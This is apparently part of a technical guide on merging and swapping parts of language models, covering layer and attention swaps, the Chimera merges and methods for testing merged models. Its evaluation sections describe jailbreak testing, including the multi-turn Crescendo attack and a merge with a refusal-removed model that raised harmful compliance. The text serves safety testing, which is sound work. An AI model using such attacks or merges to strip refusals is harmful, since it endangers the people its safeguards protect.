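A reward model that keeps the language head can still perform poorly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines rewards that compare the probability of a whole response before and after training. In a simplified case with fixed hidden states, such a reward fits the training examples perfectly but gives equal scores to responses made of tokens it has not seen, so its accuracy on them is 50%. A separate reward head can do better because it reads the hidden states, which may be similar for similar responses. The yes-or-no method avoids this problem because it always uses the same two tokens.

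The design of a new head also matters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares three heads using the same training data and underlying model. The head that outputs plain scores averaged 62.3, the one that predicts quantiles of the score averaged 64.1, and the one that builds a full distribution of scores in repeated steps averaged 66.2.

A model that keeps its language head can also reason in writing before it judges. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) reports that reward models that output a single score tend to overfit their training data, and that giving them written reasoning improves their results on unfamiliar tests. The benefit of generative judging may depend on model size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), single-score models did better than generative ones at 7 or 8 billion weights but improved little even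 at 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

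## Replacing layers, attention or feed-forward parts

Developers can replace whole layers of a model, or only the attention or feed-forward part of each layer. Researchers also use such swaps to find out which parts of a model its reasoning depends on.

### What a partial swap can show

If a model solves more problems after receiving one part of a reasoning model, that part probably contributes to reasoning. But it may only bring out an ability the model already had, for instance by making its answers longer. A failed swap is weaker evidence, because the new part may be incompatible with the model's other parts.

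Suppose a model's score is the product of two numbers, one from its attention parts and one from its feed-forward parts. Model A has 1 and 1, so it scores 1. Model B has −2 and −3, so it scores 6. Replacing only one of A's numbers with the corresponding number from B lowers A's score to −2 or −3, even though B's high score depends on both of its numbers.

Researchers can also leave one kind of part out when merging two models, to test whether an ability depends on that part. Moving the part into a weaker model instead tests whether it is enough to transfer the ability.

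### Moving one attention matrix

In each attention part, the query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier position gets, and the value matrix determines what information to take from it. The attention output projection then combines the results and adds them to the hidden state. Every layer has its own attention output projection, which is separate from the output head.

Shao and Wu compared DeepSeek's reasoning models with the checkpoints DeepSeek had trained them from. In the 14B and 32B models, the attention output projection had changed at least twice as much as any other kind of matrix. Shao and Wu then moved parts of DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model into its ancestor, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

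| Part taken from the reasoning model | AIME 2024 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 2,421 |
| Attention output projection | 0.200 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value matrices | 0.000 | 2,058 |
| Feed-forward parts | 0.000 | 15,532 |
| Everything | 0.233 | 11,892 |

With the new projection, the model solved six of the 30 problems instead of two, while the reasoning model solved seven. With the new feed-forward parts, it kept repeating the same few words. Shao and Wu propose that the attention output projection is the most important part for reasoning, and perhaps the only one that matters.

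The swaps only weakly support such a broad claim. The gain of four problems on one test could be partly luck, and it disappeared at 7B, where the new projection made answers longer but not noticeably more accurate. Shao and Wu blame mismatched normalisation weights, but moving those weights as well did not help, which they attribute to a poor fit with the remaining parts. A poor fit could equally explain why swapping the feed-forward parts failed at 1.5B.

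The results also depended on the test software. The swapped models often produced nonsense through a chat interface but gave coherent answers through a plain text-generation interface. A developer who tried only the chat interface might have concluded that the swaps had broken the model.

In another experiment, Shao and Wu disabled one kind of matrix at a time in layers 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B by setting it to zero. The model could still hold a conversation without the value matrices or the output projections, but it wrote nonsense without the query, key or feed-forward matrices. They suggest that the output projection mainly serves reasoning and the other parts serve conversation. The formula for attention points to another explanation:

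$$\text{attention}(x)=W_O\Big[\text{softmax}\Big(\tfrac{(W_Qx)(W_Kx)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\Big)\,W_Vx\Big]$$

Zeroing W_O has the same effect as zeroing W_V, because in both cases the attention part adds nothing to the hidden state. If W_Q or W_K is zero, each position attends equally to all the positions available to it, and the layer adds the resulting average. The model apparently performs better with no attention output in these layers than with a wrong one. A swapped part that doesn't match the rest of the model could likewise do more harm than a missing one.

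### Leaving parts out of a merge

In their λ = 0.8 merge of the Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking models, Wu and colleagues tried keeping either the feed-forward or the attention parts at their Instruct values. Keeping the Instruct feed-forward parts reduced the share of AIME 2025 answers containing the end-of-thinking marker from 99.95% to 0.68%. Keeping the Instruct attention parts left that share almost unchanged at 99.90%, but lowered the score from 80.5 to 71.5.

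Wu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward parts make the model think in steps, while attention provides the knowledge it needs to think correctly. The first claim is well supported, at least as measured by the marker. The second is too strong, because the merge without the Thinking model's attention parts kept almost three quarters of the accuracy gain over the Instruct model, which scored 46.6.

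*GRIP* (So, Wu and Lin, 2026) varied attention and the feed-forward parts separately in the same pair of models, keeping everything else halfway between the parents. It measured average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science and programming. Moving attention from its Instruct to its Thinking values kept accuracy between 69.0 and 72.2 and made answers 26% longer. Moving the feed-forward parts in the same way raised accuracy from 61.2 to as much as 78.2 and made answers 178% longer.

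The studies' results are more consistent than they seem, because a nine-point loss on AIME alone would lower a five-test average by less than two points, which is within the range that So and colleagues found for attention.

### Do the results conflict?

Shao and Wu's result at 1.5B is compatible with Wu and colleagues' results on Qwen3-4B. Shao and Wu used different models and replaced parts completely, while Wu and colleagues moved them 80% of the way. Shao and Wu also judged reasoning by correct answers, whereas the most striking result from Wu and colleagues is a count of markers. A part could improve a model's answers without making it write the marker.

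Their general claim is harder to defend, because if the attention output projection dominated reasoning in every model, leaving out all the attention matrices should have brought the Qwen3-4B merge close to the Instruct model's score. The Qwen3-4B results also show that a Thinking model's feed-forward parts can work with an Instruct model's attention, so the nonsense output at 1.5B probably came from a poor fit between the two models merged there.

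Fine-tuning that included the attention output projection improved reasoning in Shao and Wu's experiments, but this does not settle the question, because training lets a matrix adapt to the parts around it. Shao and Wu also did not train the feed-forward parts without the attention matrices for comparison. A more direct test would move only the attention output projection between the two Qwen3-4B models and measure both accuracy and markers.

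### A very large example

The German company TNG Technology Consulting used partial merging to build its Chimera models from models with 671 billion weights. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) combined DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3-0324, a chat model from the same family. Both use a mixture-of-experts design. In 58 of the 61 layers, the feed-forward part consists of 256 routed experts and a shared expert that processes every token. A small component called a router chooses eight of the routed experts for each token.

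DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera takes its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324, including the attention matrices, the router and the output head. Klagges and colleagues report that it performs at about R1's level with 40% fewer output tokens. The merge took less than an hour of processor time, according to TNG Technology Consulting's *New research paper on the "Assembly of Experts" for TNG's Chimera model* (2025).

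The paper describes the Chimera as inheriting "only" the routed experts, but these hold roughly 97% of the model's weights, at about 44 million per expert. They make up a little over half of the 37 billion weights that process each token.

Klagges and colleagues also made half-and-half merges that left out matrices that differed little between the parents. Scores stayed stable even when most shared experts and attention matrices kept their V3-0324 values, but fell once the merge left out many routed experts. This fits the evidence from Qwen3-4B that reasoning depends heavily on feed-forward parts. But leaving out routed experts also removes most of R1's weights, so scores would probably fall regardless of where reasoning ability was stored.

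Explicit reasoning appeared very abruptly as the R1 share increased. Merges usually wrote the marker that ends the reasoning if that share was at least 0.504, and usually did not if it was smaller. This was true whether Klagges and colleagues merged the whole model or only the routed experts. None of their merges was broken.

In this test, they supplied the opening marker, so the test could not show whether a merged model would start reasoning unprompted. A later release suggests that the merged model did not always do so. TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) describes a successor with a newer version of R1 as a third parent, and lists consistent use of the thinking marker as "a major improvement". The company also reports that the successor is about 20% faster than R1 and better at mathematics and science questions, though not quite as good as the newer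 R1.

The benchmarks for the first Chimera covered conversation, mathematics and programming, but not refusal of harmful requests. For risks and limitations, TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025) refers users to Microsoft's guidelines for a different model based on DeepSeek's. Those guidelines cannot show how this merge affected refusal.

### Early, middle and late layers

The table gives the AIME 2025 results of Wu and colleagues' merges of only some of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, again at λ = 0.8.

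| Layers merged | Mean@64 | Tokens | Answers with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 15,097 | 0% |
| First third | 42.5 | 32,151 | 0% |
| Middle third | 54.7 | 20,679 | 11% |
| Last third | 51.4 | 14,987 | 31% |
| First two thirds | 59.1 | 18,044 | 48% |
| Last two thirds | 69.5 | 13,159 | 100% |
| All | 80.5 | 17,574 | 99.95% |

Merging the last two thirds of the layers was enough to produce the marker in every answer. Adding the first third raised the score by 11 points, although merging it alone lowered the score by four points and doubled the length of answers. The middle and last thirds also depend on each other. Merging them separately raised the score by 8.1 and 4.8 points, while merging both raised it by 22.9. Testing one group of layers at a time would therefore underestimate what each contributes.

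So and colleagues' method, GRIP, learns a separate coefficient for each part. It has 74 in total for Qwen3-4B: one for each of the 36 attention and 36 feed-forward parts, one for the final normalisation, and one shared by the token table and output head. Every coefficient starts at 0.8. The merged model answers mathematics questions, and reinforcement learning adjusts the coefficients to increase a reward:

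$$r=1-0.4\,g \ \text{ if the answer is correct},\qquad r=0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here g rises from 0 to 1 as an answer gets longer relative to the other correct answers to the same question. A correct answer of average length earns 0.8, and one a standard deviation longer earns about 0.71.

GRIP averaged 76.5 on the five tests, using 7,930 tokens per answer. The Thinking model averaged 76.0 with 10,856 tokens, and plain interpolation at λ = 0.8 averaged 75.7 with 9,189. The reduction in length is clearer than the gain in accuracy. GRIP's largest gain was on AIME 2025, where it solved 24 problems and the Thinking model solved 22, but Wu and colleagues measured the Thinking model at 80.4 on that test, which would remove GRIP's lead. On programming, GRIP scored 51.4, below the Thinking model's 56.0.

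The method also loses much of merging's simplicity because it requires training, which took about 42 hours on eight large graphics cards. In So and colleagues' own experiments, a much simpler merge with the feed-forward parts at 0.9 and everything else at 0.5 reached a higher average accuracy of 78.2. Any advantage GRIP has is therefore in its shorter answers.

The next table shows the approximate average coefficients that GRIP learned, where 1 means the Thinking model's values.

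| Layers | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| First 9 | 0.85–0.9 | 0.75 |
| Middle 18 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Last 9 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

GRIP moved the middle and late layers furthest towards the Instruct model, although Wu and colleagues found these layers essential for explicit thinking. The reward probably explains this, because reducing the coefficients of layers that drive long reasoning can save the most tokens. The learned coefficients reflect which mixture earned a high reward and don't measure how much reasoning each layer contains.

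In another test, So and colleagues used one coefficient per layer, which gave an average of 73.5 instead of 76.5. They take this as evidence that attention and feed-forward parts need separate treatment. But they tested the simpler version after 230 training steps and the full one after 750, so some of the difference may come from the extra training.

### Swapping layers between languages

Layer swaps can also transfer a skill from one language to another. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) aimed to build models that could do maths in languages with little mathematical training data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English maths problems and another on general instructions in the target language.

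Bandarkar and colleagues found that they could return the first five and last two layers of the maths specialist to their original values without hurting its performance, which left those layers free for another use. Earlier research suggested that models trained mostly on English use their outer layers to convert other languages to and from an internal form close to English. The team replaced the maths specialist's first three to five layers, and up to two of its last, with the language specialist's. They averaged the two specialists' token tables and output layers, which worked better than taking them from the language specialist alone.

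The table gives average scores on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. The last two columns cover nine pairs of specialists.

| Language | Original model | Language specialist | Maths specialist | Whole-model average | Layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
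| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

Swapping helped in Swahili and Telugu, but the maths specialist alone did better in Bengali and Japanese. Choosing the best arrangement for each pair raised the average to 38.7 in Bengali and 40.1 in Japanese. Bandarkar and colleagues think their Japanese specialists were weak, and that the original model was already good enough at Japanese for English maths training to carry over.

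For Swahili, they also trained a single model on both kinds of data. It averaged 32.1, almost the same as the layer swap. They emphasise that the best swap reached 37.2 and the best jointly trained model only 32.8, but they chose the best swap from nine pairs in several arrangements and the best jointly trained model from three checkpoints.

These specialists had trained on only 30,000 to 40,000 examples each, so their layers still fitted together well. Averaging a few layers at each boundary brought no significant benefit. Bandarkar and colleagues expect this averaging to become necessary after longer training, but do not know at what point swapped layers would stop working together.

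### Choosing matrices by their activity

*Beyond Learning* describes a way to select individual matrices to replace, rather than whole layers. The method runs a stronger and a weaker model on the same questions and measures the average size of each matrix's output. It then copies the stronger model's matrices into the weaker model where these averages differ most.

In the main test between a pretrained model and its Instruct version, the researchers copied matrices from Gemma-2-2B Instruct into the pretrained Gemma-2-2B. With answers limited to 512 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 6% to 14%, compared with 30% for the Instruct model. The test used 50 questions, so the modified model solved seven instead of three. The researchers tried five numbers of matrices and reported the best result on those same questions, which biases the reported accuracy upward.

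The best version copied 64 of the 182 matrices in Gemma's layers, and 57 of those 64 came from attention parts. Copying about a third of the matrices is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "highly localized modules". To show that the selection method matters, the researchers would need to compare it with copying 64 matrices chosen at random.

A transplant between Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, two generations of a Microsoft model, reportedly recovered 300% of the gap between them. The figure looks impressive because the gap was only one question. The weaker model solved three questions, the stronger one four, and the modified model six. Answers were limited to 32 tokens, so the result may depend more on answering quickly than on reasoning.

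### A failed transfer to a diffusion model

A layer from one model may not work in another, even if both models started from the same pretrained weights. Researchers tried to transfer reasoning from Qwen3-4B-Thinking to SDAR-4B, which started from the same pretrained weights but is a diffusion language model, meaning it writes a block of tokens at once and refines it in several steps.

The researchers looked for a suitable layer by setting each layer's weights to zero in turn. Without layer 6, both models scored 6.25% on GSM8K, or one correct answer out of 16. However, a layer that two models both need can still do different work in each. The similarity between the models' hidden states fell from 0.89 to 0.07 at layer 6, on a scale where 1 means the same structure.

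The researchers first fine-tuned SDAR to write thinking markers, then gave it Qwen's layer 6. Its score on the full GSM8K test fell from 86–89% to 58–80%. On AIME 2024, it solved 20% of the problems within eight attempts, the same as before. In early tests on 16 questions, some of the partial merges had scored up to 100%.

Adding the Thinking model's task vector to the diffusion model produced a score of 0% on GSM8K at every strength. The researchers' explanation is that reasoning training had moved the two models' weights in nearly perpendicular directions. This doesn't convincingly explain the collapse, because task vectors for different skills are often nearly perpendicular, and many such merges still work.

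The task-vector merges may have failed because of a fault in how the researchers built or tested them, which is at least as likely as a basic incompatibility between the two kinds of model. The weakest setting added only 1% of the task vector, which would have changed even the most affected layers by about 0.2%. A whole-model SLERP merge with a 10% share of Qwen changed the model much more, yet it scored 87%, no worse than the original diffusion model.

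## How to test a merged or modified model for losses

A bad score can come from the merge itself or from a mistake in building or testing it. The easiest way to tell the two apart is to test a merge that should change nothing. Linear interpolation should return one parent exactly at λ = 0 and the other at λ = 1. If the λ = 0 model answers differently from its parent, the fault is in the merging program, the saved files or the test software. Adding a task vector at strength zero would likewise show whether such a fault caused the 0% scores in the failed transfer to a diffusion model.

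After this control, it makes sense to test in order of increasing effort, first checking the files, then taking a few quick measurements of the output, and then testing abilities and refusals.

### Files and lineage

Two models with the same pretrained ancestor may still not be mergeable, because their tokenizers or architecture variants differ. *MergeBench* (2025) gives this as one reason why many models on Hugging Face are hard to use in merging research. Another is that their quality and documentation vary widely. A developer therefore has to check the files themselves:

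1. Record the exact revision of every parent and of the common ancestor, since the files behind a public name can change.
2. Compare the names, shapes and number formats of all matrices.
3. Find out whether the embeddings are tied. If the settings file still marks them as tied after a head swap, the loading software may overwrite the new head with the token table. Comparing the head in memory with the donor's file reveals this.
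4. Run the parents' tokenizers on the same text, including long numbers, program code and every language the model will serve, and compare the token numbers.
5. Compare the chat templates, the patterns of text and special markers into which software places a conversation.
6. Check which tokens tell the software to stop. A merge that inherits these settings from a pretrained parent may finish its answer and then keep writing.

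The score that predicts some collapses from the weights also belongs here, although a low score is no reason to skip the later tests.

### Models to compare with

A merged model needs at least three kinds of comparison. Comparing it with each parent shows what the merge could have kept. Comparing it with the parents' common ancestor shows whether merging was worth doing. Comparing it with the model it will replace, which may be neither a parent nor the ancestor, shows what users will gain or lose.

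In their study of merge collapse, Lee and colleagues merged maths and code models built on Qwen2.5-7B. Their figures show why the first two are both necessary.

| Model | Average on six benchmarks | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths parent | 61.5 | 53.6 |
| Code parent | 64.8 | 41.4 |
| Common ancestor | 68.0 | – |
| TIES merge | 61.1 | 24.6 |
| PRISM merge | 67.8 | 30.2 |

The TIES merge scores seven points below the ancestor on average, but almost none of that loss appears when it is compared only with its parents. The PRISM merge beats both parents on average but shows no gain over the ancestor. Only the comparison with the maths parent on MATH-500 shows how much specialist skill both merges lost.

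Song and Zheng describe a retention ratio, the merged model's score on a task divided by the score of the parent that specialised in it. They give two ways to combine the ratios for K tasks, the ordinary average and the geometric mean:

$$R_i=\frac{P_i^{\text{merged}}}{P_i^{\text{parent}}},\qquad R_{\text{geo}}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{K}R_i\Big)^{1/K}$$

In the Qwen2.5-7B merge by Cao and colleagues, the ratios were 0.98 for sentiment, 0.72 for matching questions and 0.25 for pronouns. Their ordinary average is 0.65 and their geometric mean is 0.56, because the failed task lowers the geometric mean more. Neither average shows that the model has lost one skill, so the lowest ratio should appear beside them. Ratios also understate losses on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a fall from 50% to 25% gives a ratio of 0.5, although guessing would also score 25%.

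All the models need the same prompts and the same decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token. Differences in setup can change a score substantially. The TIES merge in the table solved 17.7% of the HumanEval programming problems in one setup and none in the model vendor's own setup. If the parents use different chat templates, the merged model needs a run with each, and one of those runs should use the template that users will get.

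A model can give different answers to the same prompt even under identical settings. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain that rounding makes a long sum depend on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch, so an unchanged model may answer differently even when it always picks the most likely token. They cite measurements in which the accuracy of reasoning models shifted by up to 9% because of such effects. Running the unmodified parent twice shows how much of the difference between it and the modified model is noise.

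### Quick checks of the output

A perplexity test finds the worst failures within minutes, but a model can be seriously damaged at a perplexity well below the limit of 100 that Lee and colleagues use. Their Model Stock merge had a perplexity of 35, compared with 8.6 for the ancestor. It averaged 53.2 on the six benchmarks, almost 15 points below the ancestor, and solved 0.6% of HumanEval problems. Investigating any clear rise over the ancestor's perplexity is safer than waiting until the model exceeds a fixed limit.

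Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same tokenizer. Suppose two models assign the same total loss of 600 to a text, but one tokenizer cuts it into 300 tokens and the other into 400. The losses per token are 2.0 and 1.5, so the perplexities are 7.4 and 4.5, even though the models predict the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference.

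KL divergence from each parent shows where the merged model's predictions have changed. Some divergence is intended, so it helps to compare these values with the divergence between the parents. An average can hide a few large changes, which reading the passages with the highest divergence can reveal. Measuring divergence separately on the first tokens of replies to harmful requests is also useful, because safety training mostly affects those tokens.

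Next, the developer lets the model write freely and uses a program to count the answers that repeat the same phrase over and over, those that never produce a stop token, and those with missing or misplaced reasoning markers. The share of answers that reach the length limit is especially important for reasoning models. If a model solves 80% of the problems it finishes but reaches the limit on a quarter of all the problems, its score is 60%. Raising the limit for all the models would show whether the merged model has lost ability or only writes longer answers.

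Reading a few dozen complete answers is still worthwhile, because a program that extracts the final number from a solution will not detect that the surrounding text has turned into nonsense.

### Abilities to test separately

An average over many tasks can stay steady while one ability disappears, so each of the following needs its own score.

| Property | What to test | What a narrower test can miss |
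|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Easy and hard problems with written solutions | Merges that still solve school problems may fail at competition level |
| Instruction following | Length limits, exact formats, several instructions at once | Deliberation can leak into a reply whose content is correct |
| Long context | Several lengths, up to the longest in use | A model may handle short texts well and fail near its limit |
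| Tool use | Whole tasks, with a program checking format and arguments | One wrong marker can turn an answer into a tool request |
| Calibration | Confidence and accuracy on the same questions | Confidence can change while accuracy stays the same |
| Refusal | Plain, reworded and adaptive harmful requests | A model may refuse a plain request and comply with a reworded one |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Refusing everything gives a perfect score on harmful requests |

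Tests should require the model to write its answers, because multiple-choice questions often miss damage. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the largest changes in a merge at full size instead of shrinking them as PRISM does. Compared with PRISM, this lowered scores by an average of 1.4 points on five multiple-choice benchmarks, but by 19.2 points on GSM8K and up to 28.6 on HumanEval.

### Sweeping the merge coefficient

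Testing a model at one value of λ reveals little about how it performs at nearby values. Lan and colleagues found that AIME 2024 accuracy for the larger Qwen3 pair jumped within a very narrow range of λ. A sweep in steps of 0.1 would have shown that there was a jump, but not exactly where. Examining hidden states would probably not have located it either, because Yang and colleagues measured a gradual change in them.

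Scores can also drop quickly as the merging coefficient rises. Lee and colleagues tested LEWIS, which uses sample data to decide which changes to keep, on the merge of maths and code models. The merged model averaged 67.6 at a coefficient of 0.3, close to the ancestor's 68.0, but fell to 56.1 at 0.5 and to at least 19 points below the ancestor at 0.7.

A practical sweep of the merging coefficient starts with steps of 0.1 and the quick checks, then uses finer steps wherever accuracy, answer length or the share of answers with reasoning markers changes sharply. A coefficient whose neighbours behave similarly is a safer choice than one at the edge of a jump, where a small later change, such as storing the weights with fewer bits, might sharply change the model's behaviour. The refusal tests need their own sweep, because the coefficient with the best task score may not be safe.

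The final score should come from questions that were not used to choose λ. Suppose nine merges all have a true accuracy of 70% and a developer tests each on 200 questions. If the nine scores varied independently, the highest would average almost 75% by luck. Merges tested on the same questions tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

### Scoring refusals

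When a test produces thousands of answers to harmful requests, another model usually judges whether each answer complies. For SkillSafe-Bench, Ma and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and the classifier published with HarmBench, and counted an answer as compliance only if both flagged it. This rule excludes false alarms raised by only one model, but it also misses any harmful answer that either model fails to flag.

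To check the rule, the researchers labelled 100 answers by hand, of which 41% were harmful. The rule agreed with them on 84%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the rule and the people had labelled answers independently, each at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.66 implies that p_e is about 53%.

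In this audit, the HarmBench classifier alone did better than requiring both judges to agree, with a kappa of 0.78. Llama Guard reached only 0.42, and the attack success rates it gave were 10 to 40 points higher. Ma and colleagues value the second judge because it protects against the quirks of a single classifier, and they report that the combined rates stayed within a few points of the HarmBench classifier's in all their adaptive tests. The audit is a rough check because it covered only 100 answers, which the researchers labelled themselves.

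A developer can use the two-judge rule for the main score, report each judge's own rate beside it, and have people read the answers the judges disagree on. These people should read answers from both the merged model and its parents. If merging changes the style of the answers, a judge may score them more strictly or more leniently, and the comparison will then show a change in safety that did not happen. The invented song lyrics in the copyright requests were an example.

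Each safety score also needs an ability score, so that a broken model is not mistaken for a safe one. Ma and colleagues reported both and kept the system prompt, decoding and chat template the same. A score on harmless requests is just as necessary, to detect over-refusal.

Testing should include adaptive attacks as well as static prompts, and more than one kind of attack. Ma and colleagues also tried Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns of conversation. It succeeded on 20% of requests with the unmerged Qwen model and on 14% after a merge with a model whose refusals had been removed, even though the merge raised compliance with plain requests from 20% to 46%. A test using only Crescendo would have made this harmful merge look like an improvement. Because an attacker can try several methods, the most useful single figure is the share of requests that succeed under at least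 one of them, measured the same way before and after merging.

### How many prompts are enough

A small test can show that a model is unsafe much more easily than that it is safe. If the true rate of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

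| Prompts without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that passes 50 out of 50 adaptive tests could thus still fail about one time in 17. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what the model will face. Public lists of harmful requests are not random samples, so the limit on the failure rate applies only to requests like those on the list.

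When a test finds some failures, the failure rate should come with an interval. Under the automatic search, Ma and colleagues give a rate of 28% for the Qwen maths merge, with a 95% interval of 17% to 42%, and 12% for the Llama maths merge, with an interval of 6% to 24%. Fifty requests are enough to find a large weakness but too few to rank models with fairly similar rates.

Ability tests have the same problem. Lee and colleagues calculate standard errors of about two points for most of their benchmarks, 0.4 for the much larger MMLU, and up to 0.8 for the average of six benchmarks, so they treat differences of less than a point in that average as ties. For AIME, with 30 problems, the standard error at 70% accuracy is over eight points. Sampling 64 answers per problem gives a precise score on those 30 problems, but it does not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing so few problems.

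### Comparing answers question by question

A parent model and a merged model usually answer the same test questions, and most of their results agree. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. Comparing the two total scores as if they came from separate tests ignores how the models' results match on each question.

The counts below are invented. Both models answer the same 500 questions.

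| | Merged model right | Merged model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parent right | 370 | 30 |
| Parent wrong | 15 | 85 |

The parent scores 80% (400 questions) and the merged model 77% (385). Merging lost 30 correct answers and gained 15. If it had made the model neither better nor worse, each of these 45 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like 45 tosses of a fair coin. With b losses and c gains, the chance of at least b losses is

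$$p=\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\Big(\tfrac12\Big)^{b+c}$$

If 30 of 45 changes are losses, p is 0.018, so chance alone would rarely produce such a result. Treating the two scores as independent gives a p of about 0.12, which might lead a developer to dismiss the loss as noise.

The number of changed answers matters as much as the difference in score. With 60 losses and 45 gains, the models would still score 80% and 77%, but p would be about 0.09. The totals are the same in both cases, so developers need to save the result for each question to tell them apart.

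Kübler and colleagues recommend this one-sided version for checking whether a modified model has become worse, and they built a tool for it on the widely used LM Evaluation Harness. In one test, they stored some of the numbers inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with fewer bits, and accuracy over several datasets fell by 0.79 points. The paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002, while error bars that treated the scores as independent were too wide to reveal the loss.

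The study tested models modified to run faster, not merges. In its example, accuracy is about 50% and the modification changes the result on about 10% of questions. Ignoring the fact that both models answered the same questions then makes the uncertainty 2.2 times too large. A merge may change many more results. If it changed half of them at that accuracy, the paired test would have no advantage, because the two models' results would match no more often than chance.

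The team also suggests removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, which cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the informative questions. This is riskier for merges, because a question whose result never changes when a model is compressed might well change when half the model's weights come from another model.

Ma and colleagues report a difference that looked large but was inconclusive. Under the automatic search, one repaired model complied with 18 of 50 requests and another with 12, a gap of 12 percentage points. Twelve requests succeeded only on the first model and six only on the second. Their two-sided test gave p = 0.24, and the gap disappeared under a different attack.

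A high p does not show that nothing was lost, since a small test may have missed the loss. An interval for the difference is more informative. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. A developer who decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to two points could not release this model on that evidence, and would need more test questions to find out whether the loss is within that limit.

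Testing many abilities also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The usual remedy is to choose the few most important tests in advance and repeat any unexpected result on new questions.

### Combined skills and hidden knowledge

Most merges are meant to produce a model that uses its parents' skills together, but most tests examine one skill at a time. *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (2024) examines whether a merged model can solve a task that needs skills A and C when one parent has learned A and B and the other C and D. It covers image classification and generation across domains, and language tasks across languages. Song and Zheng report that under such conditions the gains of many merging methods shrink considerably or fail to appear. They recommend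 testing every merged model on combined skills.

For a merge of a maths model and a tool-using model, a test of the combined skills could ask for a calculation whose result has to go into a correctly formatted tool request. Each skill also needs separate testing on equally difficult material. If the model gets 90% of the calculations and 80% of the requests right, and the errors are independent, it should complete about 72% of the combined tasks. A score of 40% would suggest that the skills interfere with each other.

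Interference between two models can also damage a skill that neither was meant to supply. *Merge to Learn* (2024) describes a model merged from three specialists, one each for science, programming and safety. It had the best overall results for general ability and unnecessary refusals, and did about as well on programming and safety as merges that added only one skill. But its science score fell sharply. When the researchers merged the specialists in pairs, the pairs' science scores pointed to a conflict between programming and safety. Building the pairs took little compute because merging needs no training. To make the same diagnosis, other developers would have to test each pair on all the skills, including those that neither model in the pair was meant to supply.

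A different approach is to examine the hidden states directly. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged the 7B Qwen2.5 Instruct model with the family's maths and code models, using five methods for each pair. They tested the parents and merges on five groups of benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They also trained simple classifiers to predict linguistic properties, such as word and sentence structure, from each model's last-layer hidden states, across more than 160 probing tasks.

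On the benchmarks, the best merges mostly scored between their parents, and merges made with TIES or DARE with TIES often scored below both. But information about word and sentence structure was often easier to read from the merged models' hidden states than from either parent's, especially in the merges with the maths model. The strongest correlations between linguistic competence and benchmark scores were only 0.14 to 0.33, and even at 0.33, one measure accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other.

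Sigrist and Waldis conclude that no single perspective is enough to evaluate a model. But probing made their merged models look better than the models' answers did, so the result does not show that benchmarks overlooked a loss. A classifier can find information that the model never uses, as happened with singular and plural subjects in the Pythia models. The study also covers only one model family, one layer and ten merges, so its correlations are imprecise. Probing may help explain a failure, for example by showing that knowledge survived but no longer reached the output, but deciding whether to release a model still requires testing its answers.

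### What developers do in practice

In *A Better lm_head for Qwen3.8-27B* (2026), the AI company Helix describes its careful, small-scale move of a service to a new checkpoint of the same model. Both checkpoints store most weights in a compressed 4-bit format, but the new one keeps the output head at 16 bits. Helix took one of its eight graphics cards out of service and ran both checkpoints on it with the same software, prompts and sampling settings.

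| Test | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a definite answer | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Tool-use tasks | 20 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Median speed, one request at a time | 142.6 tokens per second | 153.3 tokens per second |

The company then replaced the model on one card at a time while the other seven kept serving users. It pinned the revision of the files, kept the old checkpoint ready and checked a real answer from each card before moving to the next. During one step, an automatic check treated a harmless log message as a failed start and restored the old model. Users noticed no outage, according to Helix, and the company corrected the check before trying again.

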